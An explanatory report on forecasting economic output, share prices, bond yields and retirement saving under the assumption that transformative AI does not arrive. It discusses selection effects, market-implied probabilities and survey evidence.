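All five rows are about what AI can do. The panel also rated AI's effects on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts give a 24 percent chance that AI will reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11 percent chance that it will reach level 10. If those two levels count as TAI, the chance of no TAI by 2040 is 65 percent.

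That is lower than the panel's 80 percent chance of no AGI by 2039, even though economists usually expect AI's effects to come after the capability. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few people who are nearly certain of TAI raise the average much more than the median. AI could also change society profoundly without outperforming professionals in every occupation. But the chance of no TAI by 2070 is much higher, at 96 percent, if TAI is defined by economic growth, because superforecasters surveyed after the 2022 tournament gave only a 3.8 percent chance of a 15 percent jump in world output by then.

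Some published forecasts of when TAI will arrive exclude certain futures in which it doesn't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the survey's previous round, gives its forecasts on the assumption that "science continues undisrupted". Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Subtracting such a forecast from 100 percent therefore understates the chance of a world without TAI. Suppose AI has a 63 percent chance of mastering every task by 2050 if nothing disrupts science. If there is a 10 percent chance of a disruption that would cut AI's chance to 20 percent, the overall chance that AI falls short is 41 percent instead of 37.

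Forecasters' past mistakes suggest a larger correction in the other direction, toward faster AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Some forecasting researchers reply that this may be a single mistake. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so someone who underestimates the general pace will get dozens of questions wrong.

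The panel's 60 percent still looks too high. Its experts answered six months before METR's report, and similar groups have usually underestimated AI progress. A 20 to 50 percent chance that AI able to do nearly all cognitive work does not arrive by 2050 seems easier to defend. The chance that economic growth stays below 15 or 20 percent a year is probably much higher, because of the bottlenecks economists describe.

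### What could keep transformative AI away

A world without TAI could come about in several ways:

- AI research could stall. According to Hadshar, some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that more computing power would not be enough and that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. In a milder version, AI keeps improving but remains unreliable at messy, real work.
- AI companies could run out of money or electricity. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and investors could lose patience before AI earns enough to pay for the next round of data centres.
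- Governments or companies could stop it through regulation or an agreed pause. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.
- A war could destroy chip factories and power stations, or cut off the trade that supplies them.
- An economic or social collapse could end the research along with much else.
- Businesses could fail to make much use of very capable AI. This is a world without TAI only if the definition is about effects.

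These worlds would have very different economies. After an agreed pause, governments would be cooperating, and businesses might spend decades finding uses for AI just below the permitted limit. After a stall, the economy might be quite ordinary, apart from many underused data centres and much lower share prices for AI companies. A major war would leave a poorer world, whatever happened to AI. The no-TAI forecast is an average over all of these worlds, weighted by how likely each would be if TAI did not arrive, rather than by the chances people would give these events today.

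### Why war is more likely in a world without TAI

Suppose that a major war has a 10 percent chance of happening by 2050. TAI fails to arrive in 80 percent of the futures with a war and in 40 percent of those without one. Of a thousand cards that each describe an equally likely future, 100 have a war, and 80 of those have no TAI. Of the 900 peaceful cards, 360 have no TAI. So 440 cards have no TAI, and the share of them with a war is

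80 / (80 + 360) ≈ 18%

Learning that TAI is absent has nearly doubled the chance of war, although its absence did not cause any wars. This is a selection effect. Assuming no TAI excludes a larger share of peaceful futures than of violent ones, so war is more common among the futures that remain.

In the earlier example, output without TAI grew from 100 to 164 units over 25 years. If a war leaves output 30 percent lower, at about 115, the no-TAI forecast is

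0.18 × 115 + 0.82 × 164 ≈ 155

Someone who forgot the selection effect and used the original 10 percent would get 159, and someone who ignored war altogether would get 164. Accounting for the selection effect changes the average only modestly, but it nearly doubles the chance that output ends up around 115, from 10 percent to 18 percent.

The effect is much stronger when TAI is more likely. The next table holds the chance of war at 10 percent and the chance that a war prevents TAI at 80 percent, and varies only the chance that TAI fails to arrive in peacetime.

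| Chance of no TAI in peacetime | Chance of no TAI overall | Chance of war, given no TAI | No-TAI forecast of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 159 |
| 40% | 44% | 18% | 155 |
| 10% | 17% | 47% | 141 |
| 2% | 10% | 82% | 124 |

Going down this table, the only change is that the forecaster becomes more confident that AI progress will continue unless a disaster stops it. Their views on how likely war is and how much damage it does stay the same. So two people who agree about GDP in every possible future can still disagree about the no-TAI forecast, if one shares Kokotajlo's view of AI and the other shares Naam's.

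Selection can also work the other way. Hadshar reports that some forecasters thought a war might speed up AI through an arms race. If TAI failed to arrive in only 20 percent of futures with a war, the chance of war would fall from 10 percent across all futures to about 5 percent in those without TAI. The possibility of an agreed pause also makes effective governments and good relations between the great powers more common among worlds without TAI.

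Few forecasts cover war and AI together. The earlier calculation used the median forecast on the Metaculus question about reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. It gave at least a 20 percent chance of avoiding major conflict if AGI does not arrive. In October 2024 the mean of the 89 forecasts was 16.2 percent, and using it instead would raise that minimum to about 65 percent. Given these two results, it is unclear whether most worlds without AGI are peaceful.

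### "Given no TAI" is different from "if TAI were prevented"

A policymaker considering a ban on advanced AI would want to know what GDP would be if the ban succeeded. The no-TAI forecast is not an estimate of that, because it includes the higher chance of war in worlds where TAI does not arrive, and a ban would not cause those wars.

The problem is the same as in the earlier example of mask mandates, which are correlated with more deaths because governments introduce them when a pandemic is bad. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that conditional prediction markets cannot solve this problem, because they can pay out only on observed events.

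One remedy is to break the forecast down by the other causes. In the example, war is the only cause that TAI and GDP share, so the forecaster can estimate output with and without a war and then combine the two using the *original* chance of war:

E[Y if TAI is prevented] = P(war) × E[Y | war, no TAI] + P(no war) × E[Y | no war, no TAI]

This gives 0.1 × 115 + 0.9 × 164, or about 159 units, compared with 155 for the ordinary no-TAI forecast. If TAI were almost certain in peacetime, as in the table's last row, the first figure would still be 159, but the ordinary no-TAI forecast would fall to 124.

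A real forecast would need to include many causes besides war. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could handle them cheaply. At least one company is trying something like this, but no study has measured how well it works. In tests about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

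The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out an important cause or includes the wrong kind, such as a war that countries fight because one of them is about to develop TAI. Preventing TAI might prevent that war, so holding the chance of war at 10 percent would hide one of the ban's main benefits.

A company could avoid this problem by occasionally making decisions at random, because nobody could infer anything about the company from a random decision, but nobody can randomise whether TAI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute is instead testing AI forecasters in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to measure the effect of the change. They can then check whether a forecaster distinguishes that effect from a correlation. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show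 that the forecaster could identify which causes matter for TAI.

The condition "if TAI were prevented" is also incomplete unless forecasters specify how. A limit on training new models would leave existing AI in use, while a ban on advanced chips would slow other industries too.

### Why the forecast is neither a trend nor a lower bound

Today's growth trend needs several corrections before it can serve as a no-TAI forecast. Past growth came partly from an expanding workforce, and in many countries the workforce is no longer expanding. Projections of the trend also normally leave out the extra risk of war and any gains from AI that is better than today's but not transformative. These corrections could roughly cancel out, in which case the uncorrected trend would be about right, but only by coincidence.

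Output could end up below the no-TAI forecast of 164 units with or without TAI. The forecast is an average that already includes an 18 percent chance of ending up near 115 units. With TAI, output would reach 236 units in 25 years at the 3.5 percent growth that economists expect after rapid AI progress. But a chance of about 30 percent that an AI catastrophe would reduce output to nothing would be enough to bring the average of the TAI futures below 164.

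In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent. Those probabilities are too low to bring expected output below 164, especially because people could lose power while GDP keeps growing. So TAI probably raises expected output, even on modest assumptions about growth. But a planner who cares about the worst outcomes should not treat the no-TAI forecast as the bad case.

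### AI as important as electricity

AI could still matter a great deal in a world without transformative AI (TAI). The panel's experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be about as important as electricity by 2040, more than they gave to any other level on Silver's scale. They gave a combined 65 percent to the levels below agriculture, at which AI would not be transformative. So by their estimates, AI matches electricity in 35/65, or 54 percent, of the futures without TAI, which would make it the most important technology of the century.

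Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, calls something like this "AI as normal technology". *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) argues that this framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and that jobs will be radically different even without one. A forecaster who assumes that a world without TAI differs from 2026 only in having better chatbots would miss most of the changes.

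Differences within the grey zone can change GDP more than the selection effect does. Karger and colleagues note that the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised annual productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points. If AI did the same for 25 years, output would reach 190 units instead of 164. If AI raised growth to 3.5 percent a year, output would reach 236. The United States has not exceeded that growth rate over any ten-year period since 1992–2001, yet most definitions based on growth would still count it as no TAI. By comparison, the war in the example lowered the forecast by only nine units.

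Average output in the peaceful futures without TAI is 178 if AI gives the economy the smaller boost in 54 percent of them and no boost in the rest. Adding an 18 percent chance of a war that cuts output by 30 percent lowers the no-TAI forecast to 168. That is close to the trend of 164, but the possible outcomes are much more spread out than a steady trend implies.

Even without TAI, more AI becomes part of the ordinary economy each year, and forecasters have to update a no-TAI forecast to include it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have imagined a no-TAI world in which AI did no research. That world is no longer possible, and a no-TAI world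 should now be somewhat more productive than the one that forecaster imagined.

At the same time, the selection effect grows. Suppose that by 2030 AI does 45 percent of the work that people did in 2026, and the share is still rising. The model question's threshold is 50 percent, so a no-TAI forecast for 2050 would then be about worlds in which something stopped AI almost immediately and held it back for 20 years. Most of those worlds would involve a ban, a war or a collapse, even though the question's wording had not changed since 2026.

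## What can market prices say about a future without transformative AI?

Economic output in 2026 is the same whether or not transformative AI (TAI) arrives in 2040, so a forecaster who assumes no TAI can start from this year's GDP and choose a growth rate. Share prices and bond yields, by contrast, already reflect the possibility of TAI. The price of a share depends on profits decades from now, including the profits investors expect if TAI arrives. A forecaster who starts from today's share price and adds the usual return therefore includes some of TAI's expected effect on profits in a forecast that is meant to exclude it.

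### Removing TAI from a share index

Suppose an index stands at 100 and investors will learn tomorrow whether TAI is coming. If it is, the index will be worth 200, and today's price gives that outcome a weight of 20 percent. If N is the value of the index without TAI, then

100 = 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × N

and N is 60/0.8, or 75. Learning that TAI isn't coming would cut the index by a quarter.

If shares normally return 5 percent a year after inflation, with dividends reinvested, a forecaster who started from 100 would predict 323 for 2050. Starting from 75 gives 242, so the first forecast is a third too high. If investors gave up on TAI gradually rather than overnight, they would earn about 3.75 percent a year until 2050 instead of 5.

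The 20 percent is a market weight, which can differ from the probability that investors give TAI. People pay more for an asset that pays off when they need money badly. If p is the probability of TAI, and a and b are what an extra dollar is worth to investors with and without it, then

market weight = p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·b)

In each row below, investors think TAI has a 20 percent chance and would take the index to 200.

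| Value of an extra dollar with TAI, compared with no TAI | Market weight on TAI | Index without TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 11% | 87.5 |
| The same | 20% | 75 |
| Twice as much | 33% | 50 |

The top row fits a future in which TAI makes everyone rich, and the bottom row fits one in which investors lose their jobs to TAI and have only their shares left. Extinction gets no weight because no one would be alive to spend the money.

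*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who fear for their jobs. (Chen works at the Federal Reserve Board and had AI agents write almost all of the paper.) In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical investor's share, so that investor consumes 25 percent less. Given the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the investor as before, so market prices treat a 1 percent chance of the event as if it were about 3 percent. That is enough to make AI stocks roughly twice as expensive as other stocks, relative to their dividends.

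Investors might pay a lot for AI shares as insurance even if they think transformative AI is quite unlikely. This result depends on the assumed fall in consumption, and on ordinary investors being unable to buy the private stakes that would protect them better.

Nobody can observe the market weight or the value of the index with TAI. The only visible number is the price, and many combinations produce the same price:

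| Market weight on TAI | Index with TAI | Index without TAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 79 |
| 20% | 200 | 75 |
| 20% | 400 | 25 |
| 20% | 50 | 112.5 |

In the last row TAI is bad for shareholders, so the index would be worth more without it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) expects low prices for companies whose work AI could replace and high prices for those that own AI or sell what it needs. A broad index contains both kinds of company, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Contracts that pay only if TAI arrives, like the combined bets described earlier, could reveal the market weight. Turning that weight into a probability would still require a guess about what money is worth in each future.

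### What do high share prices imply about AI?

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to estimate a probability from share prices anyway. They use a standard formula in which the dividend yield (dividends divided by price) equals the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was 1.06 percent. Wachter and Wachter estimate the required return at about 8 percent after inflation by adding an assumed 5 percent reward for risk to the 2.7 percent yield on 30-year inflation-protected government bonds. Dividends would then have to grow by about 7 percent a year in the long run.

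They explain this by proposing that investors expect occasional AI booms, each of which makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Average growth of 7 percent requires a 4 percent chance of a boom each year after 2030. In their simulations of the economy from 2030 to 2050, 44 percent of the paths contain no further boom.

Those paths are probably the closest published equivalent of a long-range forecast for shares without TAI, but Wachter and Wachter report GDP for them, not the level of the index. Their formula gives a rough estimate of that level. If investors learned that dividends would grow by only 2 percent a year, and still required a return of 8 percent, share prices would fall from 94 times dividends to about 17 times, a drop of more than 80 percent.

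That figure is too large to trust. The formula divides by the gap between the required return and growth, which is only about one percentage point here, so small errors in either change the result a lot. If investors require 5 percent instead of 8, today's prices imply dividend growth of about 4 percent, and the same disappointment cuts prices by roughly 65 percent. Wachter and Wachter also attribute all dividend growth to AI booms, although dividends would presumably grow somewhat without them. Share buybacks also make dividends per share grow faster, even without a boom.

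Share prices could also be too high because investors are wrong. Wachter and Wachter consider a bubble, and a race in which companies invest expecting market shares that they cannot all win. A forecaster who assumes no TAI has to remove any bubble from share prices as well as any justified TAI premium, since a bubble in AI shares would be unlikely to survive decades without TAI.

### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

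Government bonds may be easier to interpret, because their payments don't depend on which companies succeed. Economists often relate real interest rates to growth with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ (rho) is impatience, including any yearly risk of dying before the money arrives, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

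*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this rule to AI. People who expect to be much richer save less, which raises real rates. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. People who expect extinction also have little reason to save. A 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to the rate by raising ρ. So long-term real rates should rise if investors expect TAI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly.

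Evidence from ordinary times supports the link between real interest rates and growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high yields on inflation-protected bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than data points, and none of these countries has come close to 30 percent annual growth.

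Bond prices, like share prices, average over possible futures. Take the earlier payment of 100 due in 25 years, now as a bond adjusted for inflation. If consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year and the real rate is 11 percent, it is worth only 7 today, compared with 61 at a rate of 2 percent. If TAI has a 20 percent chance of causing that growth, the bond is worth

0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 61.0 ≈ 50.2

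which corresponds to a yield of 2.8 percent. (The 20 percent is a plain probability this time, because the Ramsey rates already allow for money being worth less in a richer future.)

| What TAI would do for the next 25 years | Real rate if TAI were certain | 25-year yield if TAI has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person grows 3.5% a year | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| It grows 10% a year | 11% | 2.8% |
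| It grows 30% a year | 31% | 2.9% |
| Humanity goes extinct | – | 2.9% |

A 20 percent chance of TAI adds less than one percentage point to the yield, however extreme TAI is. A bond is worth almost nothing in a future with explosive growth, so nearly all of its price comes from futures without TAI. TAI futures supply 3 percent of the bond's price, compared with 62 percent of the mean in the GDP example with the same probability and growth rate. If the Ramsey rule is right, a long-term yield is therefore already fairly close to a no-TAI yield unless investors think TAI is likely.

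### Reasons interest rates might stay low

In their original 2023 post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either TAI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. Yields can't show which is true, because they reflect what investors believe, and few investors may expect TAI. If investors resemble the economists in the earlier survey, who predicted 3.5 percent growth even after rapid AI progress, yields would stay ordinary whether or not the investors were right.

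Chow and colleagues answer that traders who expect TAI can move interest rates by themselves, even if consumers ignore it. To do so, the traders would have to borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and aim to buy them back later at a lower price. If the real yield on the 25-year bond rose from 2 to 3 percent, its price would fall by 22 percent and the traders would profit. But if the yield fell to 1 percent first, the price would rise by 28 percent, and their lenders could demand more collateral and force them to close the trade years before events proved them right. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. If the traders held on until TAI arrived, they might be dead by then, or the profit might be worth little to them.

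Uncertainty can also push rates down. People save more when they are unsure how well off they will be, and a fuller version of the Ramsey rule subtracts a term for this:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²·Var

Var is the variance of consumption growth. Suppose γ is 2, and AI raises expected growth by one percentage point and the standard deviation of growth from almost zero to 10 points. Faster growth adds 2 points to the interest rate, and the extra uncertainty subtracts 2 points. The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower real rates for some years in roughly this way, even if it eventually raises growth.

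Interest rates may depend less on average consumption than on who does the consuming. Blockworks, a financial news site, describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In one, interest rates rise as people race to invest before AI takes over most work and owning AI becomes the only way to earn money. In the other, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains how the second result can happen. AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, but the people who buy safe bonds may expect their own wages to fall, so they save more.

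Whether growth raises interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists of new goods that people badly want, for instance, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, and they will keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but note that the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

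### How bond yields moved when companies released new models

If expecting TAI raises interest rates, yields should rise when an AI company releases an impressive model. Andrews and Farboodi tested this on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

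Many other things moved yields in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the falls could be chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around those dates, allowing for having tested many bonds at once. Random dates would produce a movement this large about 4 percent of the time when counting 15 trading days on each side of a release, and about 13 percent when counting 30. The evidence is reasonably strong over the shorter period and weak over the longer one.

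Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that roughly coincided with Metaculus forecasters moving their median date for general AI earlier, but did not clearly move around the 13 that coincided with a shift to a later date. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much in either group.

In a simple model where one person stands for all investors, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much gloomier, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

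Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI makes government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring US debt around the releases, and that cost should have fallen if investors had become less worried about default. Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy people, who save more of their income and lend it at low interest rates.

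A test with more releases makes the pattern less convincing. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the 23 open ones. The average change across all releases was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts shifted similarly around both, so beliefs about when TAI will arrive can't easily explain the difference. Investors may care who will profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

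These studies are some evidence that news about AI moves bond yields. They don't help remove the effect of TAI expectations from a yield, because they measure changes around a few dates instead of the total effect, and even the sign depends on which models are included.

### Market prices in late 2026

Real yields are now far above the levels that prompted the original argument. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real yields across major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade. The ten-year inflation-protected US bond yielded 2.89 percent on 19 November, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

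If the yield without TAI would be 2 percent, a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth over the next decade would raise it to 3.0 percent, close to the actual figure. A 50 percent chance would raise it to about 8.5 percent. So investors as a group evidently aren't behaving as if explosive growth is about to begin. But the actual yield is compatible with either a 10 percent chance or no chance, because other things can explain the rise.

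One of them is borrowing, and Robertson points to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) cites the rating agency Fitch's estimate that creditworthy US companies outside the financial sector sold about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, 33 percent more than a year earlier. Building data centres can raise interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be a waste of money.

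Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes high yields to government deficits rather than AI investment. AI shares fell sharply in early November as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but yields barely moved. Brooks argues that yields should have fallen too if AI investment were keeping them high.

Yields fell in other weeks. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reported that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in one day in mid-October during a scare about AI, despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation. It fell again on 25 November as technology shares slid and investors bought safe assets. One week of steady yields is weak evidence, particularly since deficits, AI borrowing and a rush to safety can all affect yields at once and partly cancel out.

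### Forecasting a share index or a bond yield for 2050

A share-price forecaster should state the assumed weight on TAI in market prices and the assumed value of the index if TAI arrives, because the result depends heavily on both. The S&P 500 closed at 7,302 in late November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). The index excludes dividends, so with a 5 percent return and a 1 percent dividend yield it would grow by about 4 percent a year, reaching about 18,700 in 2050 in today's money. With the weights from the first example, the no-TAI forecast is about 14,000. The other combinations that fit the same price give forecasts from 4,700 to 21,000.

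The forecaster also has to decide what investors will believe in 2050. The condition "no TAI by 2050" removes almost all of TAI's effect from that year's GDP, but share prices in 2050 will depend on profits in the decades after it. Investors might still expect TAI in 2060 and pay more for shares as a result. In that case, the forecaster can start from 100, as in the original example, but should use a lower return. Suppose that each year the market weight on news of TAI is 1 percent, and that the news would double the index. If investors expect a 5 percent return overall, the index will return about 4 percent in years without the news, because the chance of a doubling accounts for the rest. With dividends reinvested, the index would reach about 254 by 2050. This is much closer to the 242 for investors who have given up on TAI than to the 323 produced by applying the usual return to today's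 price.

Forecasts of bond yields need a smaller correction but a different starting point. Today's yield reflects a data-centre boom that would probably end without TAI and government deficits that would probably continue, so it is better to start from expected growth. If consumption per person grows by 1.5 percent a year without TAI, the Ramsey rule with the same values of ρ and γ gives a real yield of 2.5 percent. The forecaster then adds an allowance for government debt, and up to 0.9 percentage points more if investors in 2050 see a 20 percent chance of TAI in the following 25 years. In both cases, a no-TAI forecast has to include a guess about how likely TAI will seem in 2050, which a GDP forecast can mostly leave out.

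## When can a decision rest on the forecast without transformative AI?

Many people who expect transformative AI (TAI) still plan their lives as though it will never arrive. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman thought AI could seriously change society within two to five years. Kaufman took this into account in work on detecting pathogens, but kept saving for retirement and chose solar panels based on past returns and electricity prices. Kaufman argued that such choices will make little difference "if we all become rich, or dead", and matter most if AI turns out to be no more important than the internet.

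This argument for using a no-TAI forecast doesn't require TAI to be unlikely. It has four steps:

1. People should compare their options in each possible future and weight each comparison by the probability of that future.
2. If TAI arrives, all the options turn out equally well or equally badly.
3. Futures with TAI therefore can't favour one option over another, so people can ignore them when choosing.
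4. Only futures without TAI remain, so the right forecast is the no-TAI forecast.

Most of the disagreement is about step 2.

### The formula behind the argument

Let a stand for an option, p for the probability of TAI, and U for how good the result is on average. The best option is the one that maximises

p·U(a | TAI) + (1−p)·U(a | no TAI)

The decision-maker can ignore the first term only if it does not vary with a. Adding the same amount to every option leaves their order unchanged, however large or negative that amount is.

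A low probability of TAI is neither necessary nor sufficient for relying on the no-TAI forecast. Suppose option A is 10 units better than option B without TAI. If the two are equally good with TAI, A is the right choice whether TAI has a 5 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. But if B is 1,000 units better with TAI, B is the right choice even if TAI has only a 1 percent chance, because 0.01 × 1,000 is slightly more than 0.99 × 10.

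The formula also assumes that the choice does not affect p. That is true of a household's savings, but not of a government's decision to restrict AI chips. If one option makes TAI more likely, the best choice also depends on whether a world with TAI would be better than one without it, even if every option does equally well once TAI arrives.

When the decision doesn't affect how likely transformative AI (TAI) is, the right input is the ordinary forecast that assumes TAI doesn't arrive, not a forecast of what would happen if somebody prevented it.

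### Retirement saving if everyone ends up rich or dead

Elon Musk said on a podcast that saving for retirement "won't matter" in 10 or 20 years (Moneywise, *Musk says saving for retirement ‘won’t matter’ in 10 or 20 years*). *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 post by an academic who expects AGI within a decade, recommends taking the family trip to Italy now, because the money saved by waiting will add little to an already rich life if AGI goes well, and the family may be dead if it goes badly.

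Kaufman starts from nearly the same premise and saves as usual, which doesn't follow because the first term of the formula varies with the amount saved. Saving reduces consumption today whether or not TAI later makes the savings worthless, so someone who thinks TAI is likely should save less.

Suppose a worker will earn 100 units over the next ten years, after which TAI either arrives or never does. Let s be the amount saved, and let W be how much the years that the savings will pay for matter, compared with the present decade. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, the worker should maximise

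ln(100 − s) + W·ln(s)

which gives s = 100·W/(1+W). The return on savings drops out, because a higher return makes each saved dollar more useful but also means that the worker needs fewer of them.

Without TAI, this decade's savings pay for a part of retirement that matters a quarter as much as the decade itself, so W is 0.25 and the worker should save 20. If TAI has a 50 percent chance of arriving and would make savings irrelevant, W falls to 0.125 and the worker should save about 11.

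Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes a simple rule that comes close to this. People should estimate the chance that TAI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. If that chance is 50 percent, the rule gives 10. Denkenberger notes that the right amount is probably somewhat higher, as it is in this example.

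More cautious people should cut their savings less in response to the possibility of TAI. If the value of an extra dollar falls by three quarters when consumption doubles, a worker who would save 20 without TAI should still save 15 if TAI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. Being poor in old age is so bad for this worker that even a moderate chance of it justifies most of the usual saving.

In a January 2026 column carried by Advisor Perspectives, Allison Schrager describes a future in which saving matters more. AI is useful but raises productivity little at first, the data centres don't pay off, and share prices fall and stay low for years. The government collects less tax while its debts and pension promises remain. Someone who plans for a world without TAI should expect a future like this.

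Expecting to be rich later is also a weaker reason to spend now than it seems. Denkenberger points out that if TAI goes well, most things people want to do before they die will become easier and cheaper, so they lose little by waiting. Spending now makes most sense for things that nobody will be able to buy later. *Eleven Practical Ways* gives the example of time with grandparents who may not live to benefit from better medicine.

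### Retirement saving if wages disappear

TAI could instead make savings more important. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define TAI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. In their framework, the share of income going to owners of computers, robots and other physical capital then rises towards 100 percent unless governments redistribute it.

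Most people own little of that capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A worker with no savings could lose almost all their income.

In the example, suppose TAI ends the worker's wages for good. This decade's savings then have to cover both retirement and the years the worker would otherwise have worked, and W rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The table shows how much of the 100 units the worker should save.

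| Probability of TAI | TAI makes everyone rich or dead | TAI ends wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 17 | 26 |
| 50% | 11 | 33 |
| 80% | 5 | 39 |

The no-TAI answer is always 20, which is too high in one column and too low in the other. Both errors grow with the probability of TAI.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds an even larger difference in a full model of the economy. TAI raises productivity growth to 30 percent a year and replaces all human workers. A parameter called λ (lambda) determines who receives the income from the AI workers:

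- If λ is 0, every household gets an AI worker that exactly replaces its own wages. Households expect to be rich, so they save less, and for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital.
- If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer when TAI arrives gets 10 percent more AI workers. Households initially save about 80 percent of output.

Beliefs about when TAI will arrive are the same in both cases. Maresca admits that saving 80 percent is extreme and that real households would respond less. The extra saving also gives no household an advantage in the model, because they all save more and their relative wealth stays the same. But a household that based its saving on a no-TAI forecast would be badly wrong in either case.

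Economists don't know which case is closer to the truth. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models automation more generally and finds that it can raise or lower average consumption, depending partly on how many people own the automated capital. Current data place the economy near the boundary between the two outcomes.

Forum writers have argued about the same issue. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that even great abundance is finite, so something has to determine who gets what. In a discussion of the post *Eleven Practical Ways*, a commenter suggests that $1,000 invested today might be worth $1 million in 2040, when there will be better things to buy, and that wealth at the start of rapid growth might determine a person's share of resources for millions of years. The post's writer replies that governments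 will probably limit what capital can buy, and that if they don't, people with $100 billion could find ways to dispossess small investors, so having $300,000 instead of $100,000 would hardly matter.

High returns also weaken the case for saving more. For the cautious worker described earlier, a 50 percent chance that TAI ends wages raises the best amount to save from 20 to 36 if savings earn the same return with or without TAI. If TAI makes savings worth ten times as much, the best amount is again about 20, because even small savings would be enough.

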